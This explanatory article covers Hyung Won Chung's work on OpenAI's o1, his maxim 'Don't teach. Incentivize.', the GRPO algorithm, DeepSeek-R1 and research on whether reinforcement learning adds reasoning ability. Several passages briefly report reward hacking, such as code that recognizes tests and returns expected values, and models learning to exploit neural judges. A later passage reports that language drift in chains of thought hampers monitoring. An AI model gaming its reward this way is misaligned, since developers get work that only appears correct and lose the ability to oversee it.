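# Hyung Won Chung on OpenAI's o1 and reasoning through reinforcement learning

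## Chung's part in o1 and its launch

Hyung Won Chung is an AI researcher, originally from South Korea, who helped build o1, the first reasoning model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024. A reasoning model is a language model trained with rewards to write out a long stretch of working before it answers. Chung is also known for the maxim "Don't teach. Incentivize.", by which he means that a model learns more from a goal and plenty of computation than from being shown how to do a task. OpenAI's own record isn't specific enough to show that he was the source of the idea behind o1, although the maxim closely fits the model.

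### How language models learn

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. They feed it an enormous amount of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but is not necessarily helpful. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions.

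Supervised fine-tuning is the usual first remedy. Developers collect example requests with good answers and train the model further to reproduce those answers. The model is still imitating text, though from a much smaller and more carefully chosen set, and the training doesn't reward a good answer that differs from the example.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model without giving it an answer to copy. The model makes its own attempts, a person or a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The reward can come from human preferences, a second model that predicts those preferences, or an automatic check, such as comparing the last line of a math solution with the known result. If a model tries a problem ten times and gets it right twice, RL makes those two solutions more probable, even if a human would have solved the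 problem differently.

A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408, instead of having to produce the answer immediately. Researchers knew well before o1 that such text improves answers, and they usually obtained it by asking for it in the prompt or including a few worked examples.

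### What was new in September 2024

With o1, OpenAI applied large-scale RL to the chain of thought itself. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's research post accompanying the preview, reported that the training led the model to correct its own mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and change course when an approach was failing. It also reported that results kept improving with more RL and with more computation spent on each answer. The gains over GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, were large in math, coding and science.

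In the product announcement, OpenAI (2024) said the model represented a new level of capability, so it was "resetting the counter back to 1" instead of continuing the GPT numbering. OpenAI was more modest about everyday use. It expected GPT-4o to remain the more capable model for many common purposes in the near term, and o1-preview could not browse the web or accept files and images. Subscribers could send o1-preview 30 messages a week, which OpenAI raised to 50 within days. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a smaller model aimed mainly at coding and priced 80% lower. Human raters who compared anonymized answers preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin in data analysis, coding and math, but not on some natural language tasks. OpenAI has since retired o1-preview from its developer interface and marked o1 as deprecated.

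OpenAI also hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary instead. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage and the wish to monitor chains of thought that it had not trained to look presentable. Neither of the two September posts describes the RL algorithm, the rewards or the training problems. Outsiders who do not know the method can hardly work out who thought of it.

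### Chung's career

By Chung's own account, he took a PhD at MIT and then joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, where he worked on whatever was holding back further scaling. This included engineering work on T5X, a system he helped build for training large models across many chips. He was also one of many co-authors on the paper about PaLM, a large language model from 2022, and he worked on Flan, a project that fine-tuned models on a broad collection of tasks phrased as instructions. The main Flan paper, *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, lists him first, with an asterisk he shares with Le Hou, Shayne Longpre and Jason Wei. Flan used large-scale supervised fine-tuning and was one of the best-known attempts to teach language models by example, though Chung would later tell audiences not to teach models.

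Before joining OpenAI, he had also co-authored two 2022 papers on chain-of-thought prompting, one on whether it could solve especially hard benchmark tasks and one on how it performed in different languages. Wei co-authored both. The two men moved from Google to OpenAI together in 2023, according to The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* (2025).

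On his homepage, Chung describes himself as a foundational contributor to OpenAI's o1-preview, the full o1 and Deep Research, a tool from February 2025 that searches the web and compiles reports. For o1, OpenAI gave him that title. He also says he led the training of Codex mini, a small model for programming, and it is the only OpenAI project on the page for which he claims a leading role.

In July 2025 Wired reported that Chung and Wei were leaving for Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was then hiring heavily for a new "superintelligence" team. According to The Decoder, which calls it the "superalignment" team, apparently by mistake, Wired relied on multiple sources, and the two researchers' internal Slack accounts at OpenAI were no longer active. Sherwood News' *Two more top OpenAI researchers defect to Meta* also relies on Wired, so it doesn't independently confirm the move.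 Chung's homepage still named OpenAI as his employer in January 2026. This is weak evidence against Wired's reporting, because people often neglect their homepages and his mentions no project after Codex mini, but it leaves his present affiliation unsettled.

### What OpenAI's credits establish

OpenAI's credits page for o1 divides contributors to the reasoning research into tiers and lists Chung once, as one of 21 "Foundational Contributors". Seven others appear under "Leadership": Jakub Pachocki, Jerry Tworek, Liam Fedus, Lukasz Kaiser, Mark Chen, Szymon Sidor and Wojciech Zaremba, with the word "overall" next to Tworek's name. The page then lists 47 core contributors, a larger group of contributors, program managers, executives and several safety teams. The foundational contributors are in alphabetical order by first name, so Chung's position as seventh does not indicate rank.

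OpenAI placed Chung in a small group near the top of a very large project, but it did not say what "foundational" means. The word could refer to people who joined early, people whose work the rest depended on, or a mixture of the two. The company also didn't attach tasks or dates to the names, so the list doesn't distinguish someone who first proposed running RL on chains of thought from someone who built the software that made it possible or someone who found the right training problems.

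Journalists can cite the same credit for any of the 21. When Meta made Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of its superintelligence group, Fortune (2025) called Zhao a key researcher on o1 and cited Zhao's listing among the "foundational researchers". OpenAI chose three others from the tier, Ahmed El-Kishky, Hongyu Ren and Giambattista Parascandolo, to give a talk explaining the model to its community in October 2024. OpenAI's forum page *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) introduces the talk as the work of "key contributors".

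According to secondhand accounts, Wei wrote that Chung saw the power of RL as early as late 2022. Wei's *Thoughts*, an index of his short essays, lists one from 2023 titled "Hyung Won" and one from 2024 titled "People who influenced me", but the titles alone don't confirm the remark. If Wei did write this, it would be good evidence that Chung had an early conviction about RL, since Wei was a close collaborator. It would not show which parts of o1 came from Chung, who was still at Google in late 2022, when OpenAI was already using RL on human preferences to train ChatGPT.

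### The launch demonstrations

Around the time of the preview, OpenAI released short videos of o1-preview at work. In one, transcribed on the language-learning site VoiceTube, a presenter asked for an English translation of a badly garbled Korean sentence. Korean script groups consonants and vowels into syllable blocks, and the presenter had added consonants that did not belong in the blocks and had also altered sounds and whole phrases. Native readers undo such changes almost automatically. GPT-4o replied that it could not understand the text. o1-preview worked for 15 seconds, approached the task as deciphering first and then translating, and produced a sentence to the effect that no translator on Earth could read this but Koreans easily can. The presenter called the translation perfect.

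The transcript does not name anyone, and neither OpenAI's credits nor Chung's homepage connects him with the video. Many viewers will assume he is the presenter because he is Korean and worked on the model, but the example should not be attributed to him. As evidence about o1-preview, it is a single prepared case. Unlike a benchmark score, it illustrates that a model trained to reason could also reason through a puzzle that looks at first like a language task.

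Chung's part in the December launch is much better documented. On December 5, 2024, OpenAI released the full o1 in a livestream, the first in a series held over twelve weekdays. In the transcript on VoiceTube, the presenters give only their first names and say they are research scientists who helped build o1. A caption in Sherwood News identifies them as Chung, Max Schwarzer and Wei, with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, beside them. Schwarzer compared the new model's speed with the preview's, and Wei demonstrated a setting that uses more computation on a chemistry problem. Chung showed that o1 could now take images as input.

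Chung had drawn a data center in space by hand: the sun, a solar panel, racks of chips, a pump and a large cooling panel. Space has no surrounding air or water to carry heat away, so the heat can leave only as radiation. Chung asked the model for a lower bound on the area of cooling panel needed for a 1-gigawatt data center. The power figure appeared only in the drawing, and he had deliberately left out the panel's temperature to see how the model would handle the gap. Within about 10 seconds, o1 noted the missing temperature, assumed a value near room temperature and calculated an area of 2.42 million square meters, which Chung put at about 2% of San Francisco's land area. A colleague remarked that Chung's doctorate was in thermodynamics and that he had joked for years about never getting to use it at work.

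The answer is easy to check. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power *P* that a surface radiates:

*P* = *εσAT*⁴

Here *A* is the area, *T* the absolute temperature in kelvins, *σ* a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power) and *ε* the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the surface radiates compared with an ideal one. At 300 K (27 °C) and an emissivity of 0.9, each square meter of a single face gives off about 413 watts. One gigawatt divided by 413 watts per square meter is 2.42 million square meters, the figure Chung read out. The 300 K and the 0.9 are a reconstruction, since he skipped the details of the model's calculation. An ideal radiator at 292 K gives the same area.

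The model's figure of 2.42 million square meters is a correct estimate for a one-sided panel at room temperature, but it is not clearly a lower bound. Chung praised o1 for consistent assumptions that kept the area as small as possible, but other reasonable assumptions make it much smaller. A flat panel in space can radiate from both faces, which would halve the area to about 1.21 million square meters. A hotter surface also radiates heat faster, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a one-sided panel at 350 K (77 °C) would need only about 1.31 million. These figures ignore sunlight falling on the panel, which would increase the required area. Chung did not read the written prompt aloud, and it may have specified a single face. Even then, if the prompt left the temperature open, the problem has no definite minimum area.

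## The idea behind "Don't teach. Incentivize."

Chung's maxim is the title of a talk he gave at MIT. The talk went online in September 2024, the same month as o1-preview, but its main premises already appear in the guest lectures that Wei and Chung gave in April 2024 in *Stanford CS25*, a course on transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. Chung therefore didn't derive those premises from the results OpenAI published with o1. He may have had unpublished results in mind, since he already worked at OpenAI and his host at Stanford listed reasoning among the things he had worked on.

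### Cheap computation and built-in assumptions

Chung opened the Stanford lecture by advising students to look for the main force behind a change instead of chasing every new development. When a pen falls, for example, air acts on it in ways too complicated to work out by hand, but gravity alone predicts its path well enough. He argued that the main force in AI research is the falling price of computation. He showed a chart by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, that covers more than a century, and said the same money buys about ten times as much computation every five years. At that rate, a fixed budget buys 10,000 times as much after 20 years. Researchers don't improve nearly that fast, so he told them to choose methods that get better as computation gets cheaper.

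His second premise concerns the usual alternative, building some idea of how people solve the problem into the model. Chung objected that nobody understands human thinking at a low level, so researchers end up modeling something they know very little about. A built-in assumption narrows what the model can learn, which helps while computation is scarce but later holds the model back. Chung took this from Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which he called the most important piece of writing in AI.

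Chung thought researchers should add the assumptions a method needs at the current scale and remove them when more computation is available. Removing them all at once would leave the method with too little structure, and it would need more computation than anyone has. He thought researchers were good at adding assumptions but neglected to remove them, because they can publish a paper about a clever new component but get little credit for taking one out.

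His main example was the original transformer of 2017. It has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, each with its own parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This suited translation, the popular task of the time, because one half could specialize in English and the other in German. GPT-3 and many later models use the same parameters for input and output. Chung argued that separate parameters make little sense for a general model, which ought to combine what it has learned from English and German text. Moreover, in a chat, the model's reply becomes part of the input for the next turn.

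Chung's own Flan project illustrates how such an assumption can seem better than it is. The team spent 99% of its time on PaLM, which has a single stack, and three days on T5, an older Google model with separate halves for input and output, but T5 gained much more from the fine-tuning. Chung hypothesized that the 1,832 academic tasks in the training mix had long inputs and short answers, because long answers are hard to grade, and so happened to match the assumption built into T5 that input and output are different kinds of text. The explanation is plausible, but the two model families also differed in size and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the architecture. Chung told the audience that the lecture was strongly opinionated and that he wasn't claiming to be right.

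Sutton's version of the lesson is milder than Chung's in places. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he said prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle, although researchers attached to human knowledge have tended to neglect learning. He also said AI needs sophisticated algorithms, as long as they scale with computation, whereas Chung had summed up 70 years of AI research as more general methods plus more data and computation, "not fancy things".

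### Why predicting text could produce general skills

The third premise is that next-token prediction trains a model on an enormous number of tasks at once. Wei explained this at Stanford. A model needs a fact to continue "the capital of Azerbaijan is", has to recognize the reviewer's opinion to finish a review that ends "the movie was", and has to calculate to complete an arithmetic answer key. Many of the tasks have no obvious name. Wei went through a Wikipedia sentence about Joe Biden's first marriage one word at a time. Predicting the wife's surname required knowledge of the world and predicting the comma required knowledge of punctuation, but he could not say what skill the word "student" tested.

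In the MIT talk, Chung treated this kind of training as a weak incentive. It rewards any skill that improves the predictions, without specifying which. If a model faced only a few tasks, the easiest solution would be to memorize a pattern for each. With an enormous number of tasks, learning general skills becomes easier. For example, a model learning to add two whole numbers from 0 to 999 faces a million possible pairs. It could store every sum, or it could learn the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. Memorizing is less work if the model needs only 20 sums, but learning the rule is far less work if it needs all of them.

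Chung's conclusion follows if the premises hold. Developers cannot list every skill they want a model to have, and whatever they teach directly carries their assumptions. A model learns any single skill more slowly through incentives than through direct teaching, but cheap computation can make up for this.

The argument shows that general skills would be the efficient solution, but the evidence that training finds them is mixed. Wei examined 202 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. On 33% of them, accuracy stayed at zero as models grew and then rose suddenly. It improved smoothly on 29% and stayed flat on 22%. One would expect sudden jumps if large models acquire methods that small ones cannot use, although some researchers attribute the jumps to the choice of metric. Wei responded that the abilities are real. He offered only what he called "hand-wavy" reasons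 why bigger models predict better. One was that a small model that is still poor at grammar has no capacity left for getting a math problem exactly right.

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more doubtful. They tested models on algorithmic tasks in obscure programming languages and concluded that the models' reasoning overfits to the training data and transfers poorly. The models they tested are now well over a year old. Their proposed remedy is also close to Chung's way of thinking. They consider text prediction too weak an incentive, so they would replace next-token pretraining with RL from scratch, beginning with artificial tasks.

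### Where teaching ends

One workable way to distinguish teaching from incentivizing is by what the training signal specifies. In *teaching*, the developer supplies the steps as part of the training target, and the model scores worse if it departs from them, even when it reaches the right result another way. In *incentivizing*, training scores the result and leaves the method to the model.

Grammar learned from raw text falls on the incentive side. For each token, pretraining minimizes a quantity called the loss:

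*L* = −log *p*(next token | preceding text)

Wei's example was "Dartmouth students like to". If the next word is "drink" and the model gave it a probability of 0.6, the loss is about 0.51. At a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. Nothing in the formula refers to verbs or plurals. A model learns that "students" takes "like" and not "likes" because this improves its predictions across millions of sentences, without being told how to represent the rule.

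Sutton would object to this classification. He argued in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025) that large language models are a dead end. He sees predicting human text as imitation without a goal, which would make all of pretraining a form of teaching. He told Sequoia Capital that having a goal is central to intelligence. He also called language models both a positive and a negative example of his bitter lesson. They absorbed the internet and scaled enormously, but the internet is finite, and he expects their dependence on human knowledge to hold them back eventually.

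The best reply is that predicting a text can require skills its writer never used. A puzzle book prints a sudoku and, further on, its solution. The puzzle's maker may have started from a finished grid and erased numbers, without having to solve anything. A model given the puzzle first has to solve it to predict the solution. In this sense pretraining has a goal, a low loss, but doesn't prescribe how to reach it.

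Sutton still has a point that imitation limits how good a model's answers can be. Most text is not like a sudoku, and the best prediction for how a muddled argument continues is more muddled argument. A model in pretraining gets no credit for an answer better than the one on the page. Pretraining therefore trains the model to imitate the text, but it also gives the model an incentive to develop internal methods for predicting that text, and Chung's argument depends only on this incentive.

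Training on worked solutions is a clear case of teaching, even though supervised fine-tuning normally uses the same formula as pretraining. Suppose the example computes 17 × 24 as 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4. The loss applies to each of those steps, so training pushes the model toward that method and gives it no credit for computing 24 × 10 plus 24 × 7, which also makes 408. This differs from the grammar case because the data spell out the method. Web text also contains textbooks and answer sheets, so the same pretraining run can incentivize grammar and teach multiplication. Strictly, the maxim is about how a model acquires a particular skill, so a whole stage of training may not fit neatly into either category.

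The purest incentive of the three is a reward for the correct final answer. If an automatic check gives a point for 408, both routes earn it, and so does any other route to 408, including one no human has thought of. Researchers call this a verifiable reward, and people usually associate it with o1.

It also has a practical weakness, which is that RL has nothing to reinforce until the model succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving it in 100 tries. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei sensibly concludes that imitation is necessary at first, but that beating the teacher takes RL on the model's own attempts. Taken literally, "Don't teach" is too strong. Chung's advice at Stanford to use structure while it is needed and then remove it fits the evidence better.

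### Getting what the reward measures

A second problem with a final-answer reward is that it can reward solutions that reach the right answer the wrong way, and more computation can make this worse. A solution with two mistakes that cancel out still earns the point for 408. According to AI Explained's *o1* (2024), a video analysis of the model, OpenAI's researchers ran into such false positives in 2021. A model that is free to find better methods than its developers know can also find ways to earn the reward that they didn't intend. In programming, for example, a reward for passing tests can favor code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected values.

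In the same video, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, credits RL with every stunning example of creativity in AI and says that it can produce solutions people may not understand at all. He worries about what such a creative system would do if it acted in the real world over long periods to achieve an outcome that humans judge to be good. He thinks the problem can be solved, but not by the more naive approaches.

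Both difficulties are greater when a developer wants good conduct, because no program can check conduct the way it checks an answer like 408. Suppose graders reward a model for refusing to help burglars. The model could earn full marks by learning to protect victims or by refusing every question about locks, and the graders couldn't tell which from the scores unless they also tested a legitimate request, such as a locksmith asking for advice. Developers respond by explaining what they want as well as rewarding it. Chung's maxim was about skills, and he did not apply it to these methods, but they are a useful test of how far it extends.

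Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, is the most direct case of teaching. Developers first train the model on the text of safety rules, so that it can reason about them before it answers, and then apply RL. Without the first stage, the model would have to infer the rules from its rewards.

Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, relies more on reasons. In January 2026 it published *Claude's new constitution*, which it uses to train its Claude models. The constitution replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. OpenAI made a comparable change in October 2026 to its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. It reorganized the guidance around five values and removed much of the detailed advice on style, saying that more capable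 models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. OpenAI is also exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter.

These revisions are partly consistent with Chung's view. A long list of specific rules resembles the built-in structure he criticized at Stanford, which helps a weak model and can constrain a strong one. But neither company replaced its rules with a reward alone. Both explained more of the purpose behind the rules to the model. This is still teaching, although it teaches aims and leaves the model to work out more of how to apply them. A written explanation gives the model evidence about which of several equally rewarded behaviors the developers intended, though it doesn't guarantee that the model will adopt their aims.

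The maxim is most convincing as advice about methods. Chung's premises give a reason to think that a model with enough computation can find a better way to multiply or write code than the one its developers would have shown it, but no comparable reason to think it will discover which goals they ought to have set. Someone has to choose a goal before there can be an incentive, and when the goal concerns values, much of the difficulty is in stating it well.

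Chung's closest documented connection to this subject is the deliberative alignment paper, which he lists among his publications. The paper has more than ten authors, so this is weak evidence of his own views. In a 2025 talk on AI as a form of leverage, Chung called continued scientific progress the single most important purpose of AI. He looked forward to systems that generate new ideas and do research around the clock, possibly better than human scientists. He did not discuss safety or how to align such systems with the goals people intended.

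## Reinforcement learning on chains of thought as an incentive

RL that rewards only the final answer and leaves the chain of thought up to the model fits Chung's maxim. Applying the maxim to o1 is an inference, because Chung mentions his work on o1 in his 2025 talk but doesn't describe its training as incentivizing.

An unnamed OpenAI researcher came closer to making the connection in a launch video transcribed on VoiceTube. The researcher says that the obvious way to train a model to reason is to have people write out their thinking and train on that, but that the "aha moment" came when the team saw that a model trained with RL to produce and refine its own chains of thought could do even better. The transcript doesn't identify the speakers, so there is no basis for crediting Chung with the remark. The researcher also doesn't say how much better the model did.

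One likely reason is that people rarely write down how they think. In his lecture slides, Wei contrasts most reasoning on the internet with the inner "stream of thought" he wanted from a model, in which it tries an approach, notices that it seems wrong and tries another. A textbook prints the solution that worked and leaves out the failed attempts, so a model that imitates textbooks is trained on few examples of anyone recovering from a mistake. Another speaker in the launch video had long been frustrated that models never questioned their errors, and said that an early o1 model began to do so as its math scores rose.

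### One training step

*o1 a technical primer*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, quotes OpenAI's short description of o1's unpublished algorithm as one that "teaches the model how to think productively". Chung rejects teaching in his maxim, though OpenAI was probably using "teaches" loosely.

The best-known public method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In March 2026, *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* called it the de facto algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

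Suppose a model writes eight chains of thought for one math problem, and two of them end in the correct answer. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. GRPO turns each reward *r* into a weight *A*, called the advantage, by comparing it with the rest of the group:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct chain gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of every token in the correct chains and lower it for every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to these weights.

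Nobody tells the model which line of a chain was good, so a pointless detour in a correct chain gets the same +1.73 as the decisive step. Useful habits still become more common over time because they occur more often in chains that succeed. If the model checked its work in the two correct chains and two of the wrong ones, the weights on checking add up to about +2.31. A habit that appeared in one correct chain and three wrong ones would get a total of zero, because it occurred at the same rate in both groups. Rewarding correct answers can therefore encourage the model to check its work even though no one asked it to.

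The weights also depend on how hard the problem is for the model. A correct chain gets a weight of +2.65 if it is the only correct one of eight, but +0.38 if seven are correct. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

GRPO mainly saves memory. Proximal Policy Optimization, the older method it simplifies, usually needs a second model of about the same size to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward. Both methods limit how far a single update can move the model. DeepSeek also penalizes the model for differing too much from a reference copy.

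### DeepSeek's open test

In January 2025 DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which later appeared in Nature. Its subtitle begins "Incentivizing Reasoning Capability in LLMs", and it describes two models, of which R1-Zero is the purer test of that idea. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a base model with 671 billion parameters. It skipped supervised fine-tuning because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

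DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. A program checked each answer against the known result or a set of software tests. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the judge because it had found that models in large-scale RL learn to exploit such judges. Each training step used 32 problems with 16 chains each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million chains.

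On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Both figures are well above the average human competitor's score. The chains of thought also grew much longer, although no reward depended on length. Part of that growth came from DeepSeek doubling the maximum length after about 8,200 steps, when length and accuracy both jumped.

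During training, the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often when it reconsidered its work. DeepSeek published one example, in which the model stops partway through solving an equation, writes that it has had an "aha moment", and then squares both sides, which it had already done at the start. The model really does go back over its work, and this is probably useful, but writing "aha moment" is poor evidence that it had an insight.

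DeepSeek's summary is very close to Chung's maxim. DeepSeek wrote that instead of explicitly teaching the model to solve problems, "we simply provide it with the right incentives". The paper doesn't credit him with the idea, but it cites his work on supervised fine-tuning as an example of the approach whose limits DeepSeek wanted to overcome.

R1-Zero had no worked examples during RL, but it had seen many in pretraining. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining data contained a lot of math and code, and that some web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models, which it says it did not include deliberately. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, writes in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* that he suspects the same training would fail on older base models that had not seen instruction-style data. In his lecture for the RLHF Book's *The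 Rise of Reasoning Models*, he says that base models became good enough for this kind of RL only around 2024.

### Why R1 brought examples back

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The model was also weak at following instructions and ordinary writing. For R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek went back to the base model and alternated supervised fine-tuning with RL. It began with a "cold start" of a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent for R1-Zero and each stage of R1. CNMO is a Chinese math olympiad, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly.

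| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 |
| R1, stage 1 | Cold-start examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 |
| R1, stage 2 | RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| R1, stage 3 | Examples of reasoning and general tasks | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| R1, final | RL on reasoning and preferences | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 |

The IF-Eval column shows that the examples did what DeepSeek wanted. They also worked surprisingly well for math. A few thousand of them raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, about 70% of the gain R1-Zero made through RL. Final R1 slightly beats R1-Zero on AIME but remains more than nine points behind it on CNMO. Teaching with a small set of examples therefore produced a readable model and most of the improvement, though on some tests it may have lost a little of what unrestricted RL had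 found. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that supervised fine-tuning is not strictly necessary for long chains of thought but makes training simpler and more efficient.

DeepSeek also added a reward for staying in one language, equal to the share of words in the chain that belong to the target language. This reward slightly lowered performance. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) gives a general reason to expect such a cost. It proves that RL with verifiable rewards allows the language of the chains to drift without limit, whereas supervised fine-tuning does not, and that developers cannot restrain the drift without limiting the expected reward. If this holds for the most capable models, it is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise them by reading their chains, as OpenAI said it wanted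 to do with o1.

In Koller's experiments, drift appeared specifically when the task required reasoning that could not be drawn out of the base model. R1-Zero's base model was trained mostly on Chinese and English text, which is how DeepSeek explains R1-Zero's mixing of languages. That explanation is sufficient, so the mixing need not be a sign that R1-Zero had learned something new.

### Whether RL adds ability

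The most important objection to the incentive account is that RL may only make a model better at choosing among solutions it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k. A model gets *k* tries at a problem and passes if at least one is correct. If its chance of success on a single try is *p*, then

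pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem on 2% of tries has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If RL raised that rate to 60%, pass@1 would be 30 times higher, but pass@256 would hardly change. With many tries, pass@k shows roughly which problems a model can solve at all.

Yue and colleagues compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further with RL. The RL versions solved more problems when each model had one try, but with tens or hundreds of tries, the base models overtook them on every math benchmark. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version at 128 tries.

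Training on correct answers can make some problems harder to solve. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 20% of tries and another on 2%. RL strengthens a method that suits the first problem, raising its success rate to 80%. The model then uses the unusual method that the second problem needs less often, and the success rate on that problem falls to 0.05%. Average accuracy on one try rises from 11% to about 40%, but the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 256 tries falls from 99.4% to 12%.

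Lucky guesses are a serious problem for this measure. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. The researchers therefore read the chains for the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25, and the RL version for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had valid chains for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the RL version for four of six. The samples are small, but they make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole result.

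Nvidia researchers replied in May 2025 with ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems its base model could not solve in any number of tries. They argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, first circulated in June 2025, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) objected to the measure instead. They counted a try as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and under this stricter rule the RL models kept an advantage over their base models. The rule is better in principle, but it relies on another model to judge a very large number of chains, and that model can also be wrong. Yue and colleagues checked chains by hand, which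 is more reliable, but they checked far fewer.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as new. A base model gives every possible text some tiny probability, so with enough tries it would produce any solution. Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that RL goes beyond sharpening when it chains together skills that the base model has only separately. For example, a model may be better at checking a solution than at finding one, and RL can reward long chains that alternate between the two. Suppose a base model stops to check a step one time in ten, and a hard problem needs six such checks. It would make all six about once in a million attempts, so in practice it could not solve the problem even though it already had the separate skills.

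The 2026 evidence suggests that ordinary RL usually does less than this. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) divided 30 AIME problems by how well an open 7-billion-parameter model handled them before RL. Most of the improvement came on problems the model already solved sometimes. After training, it still failed all 32 attempts at most of the problems where it had failed all 32 before. He calls this the Matthew effect, after the biblical line about giving more to those who already have. It happens because a group of answers that are all wrong produces no weights in the training step. He proposes a training method called Never Give Up to counter it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which controls the difficulty of the problems during training, can take a model beyond the reasoning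 capacity of its base model.

Bouyarmane (2026), in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, found that training on only one or two tokens of each chain, about 0.05% of the total, usually worked at least as well as training on all of them. Most of the experiments used a stronger model to guide a weaker one, but the result also held for RL with verifiable rewards. This finding is easier to explain if the model already has most of the skill and needs to change only a few decisions. Still, a few decisions, such as whether to go back and check, can determine the rest of the chain.

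On balance, RL with verifiable rewards mainly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. It can extend the model's reach if training is long enough or includes a way to produce some first successes. This falls short of the strongest reading of Chung's maxim, in which the model finds methods that nobody gave it. The added reliability is still very valuable, because most users ask a question only once. Whether the same is true of o1 remains unsettled, since outsiders can't compare it with its base model, which OpenAI has not released.

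### Tasks without a checkable answer

No program can check whether an essay is good, so for R1 DeepSeek also used rewards from a neural network trained to predict preferences. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them in longer runs. Even so, R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests graded by GPT-4, rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in that stage. RL can therefore work without an exact check, at least for a while. The size of the gain is less certain, because DeepSeek had used the test's prompt format to create its preference data.

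An imperfect judge can still be useful. If it accepts 80% of good essays and 30% of bad ones, the average reward favors good essays. But its mistakes follow patterns. If it accepts 90% of bad essays that sound confident, RL will reinforce a confident tone over quality, and further training will make the problem worse.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They accept that progress on verifiable tasks has been rapid, but in their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This is consistent with RL working best where answers are easy to check. It doesn't prove that the reward is the cause, since open-ended research is also longer and messier than a math problem. The researchers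 plan to repeat the tests with better models.

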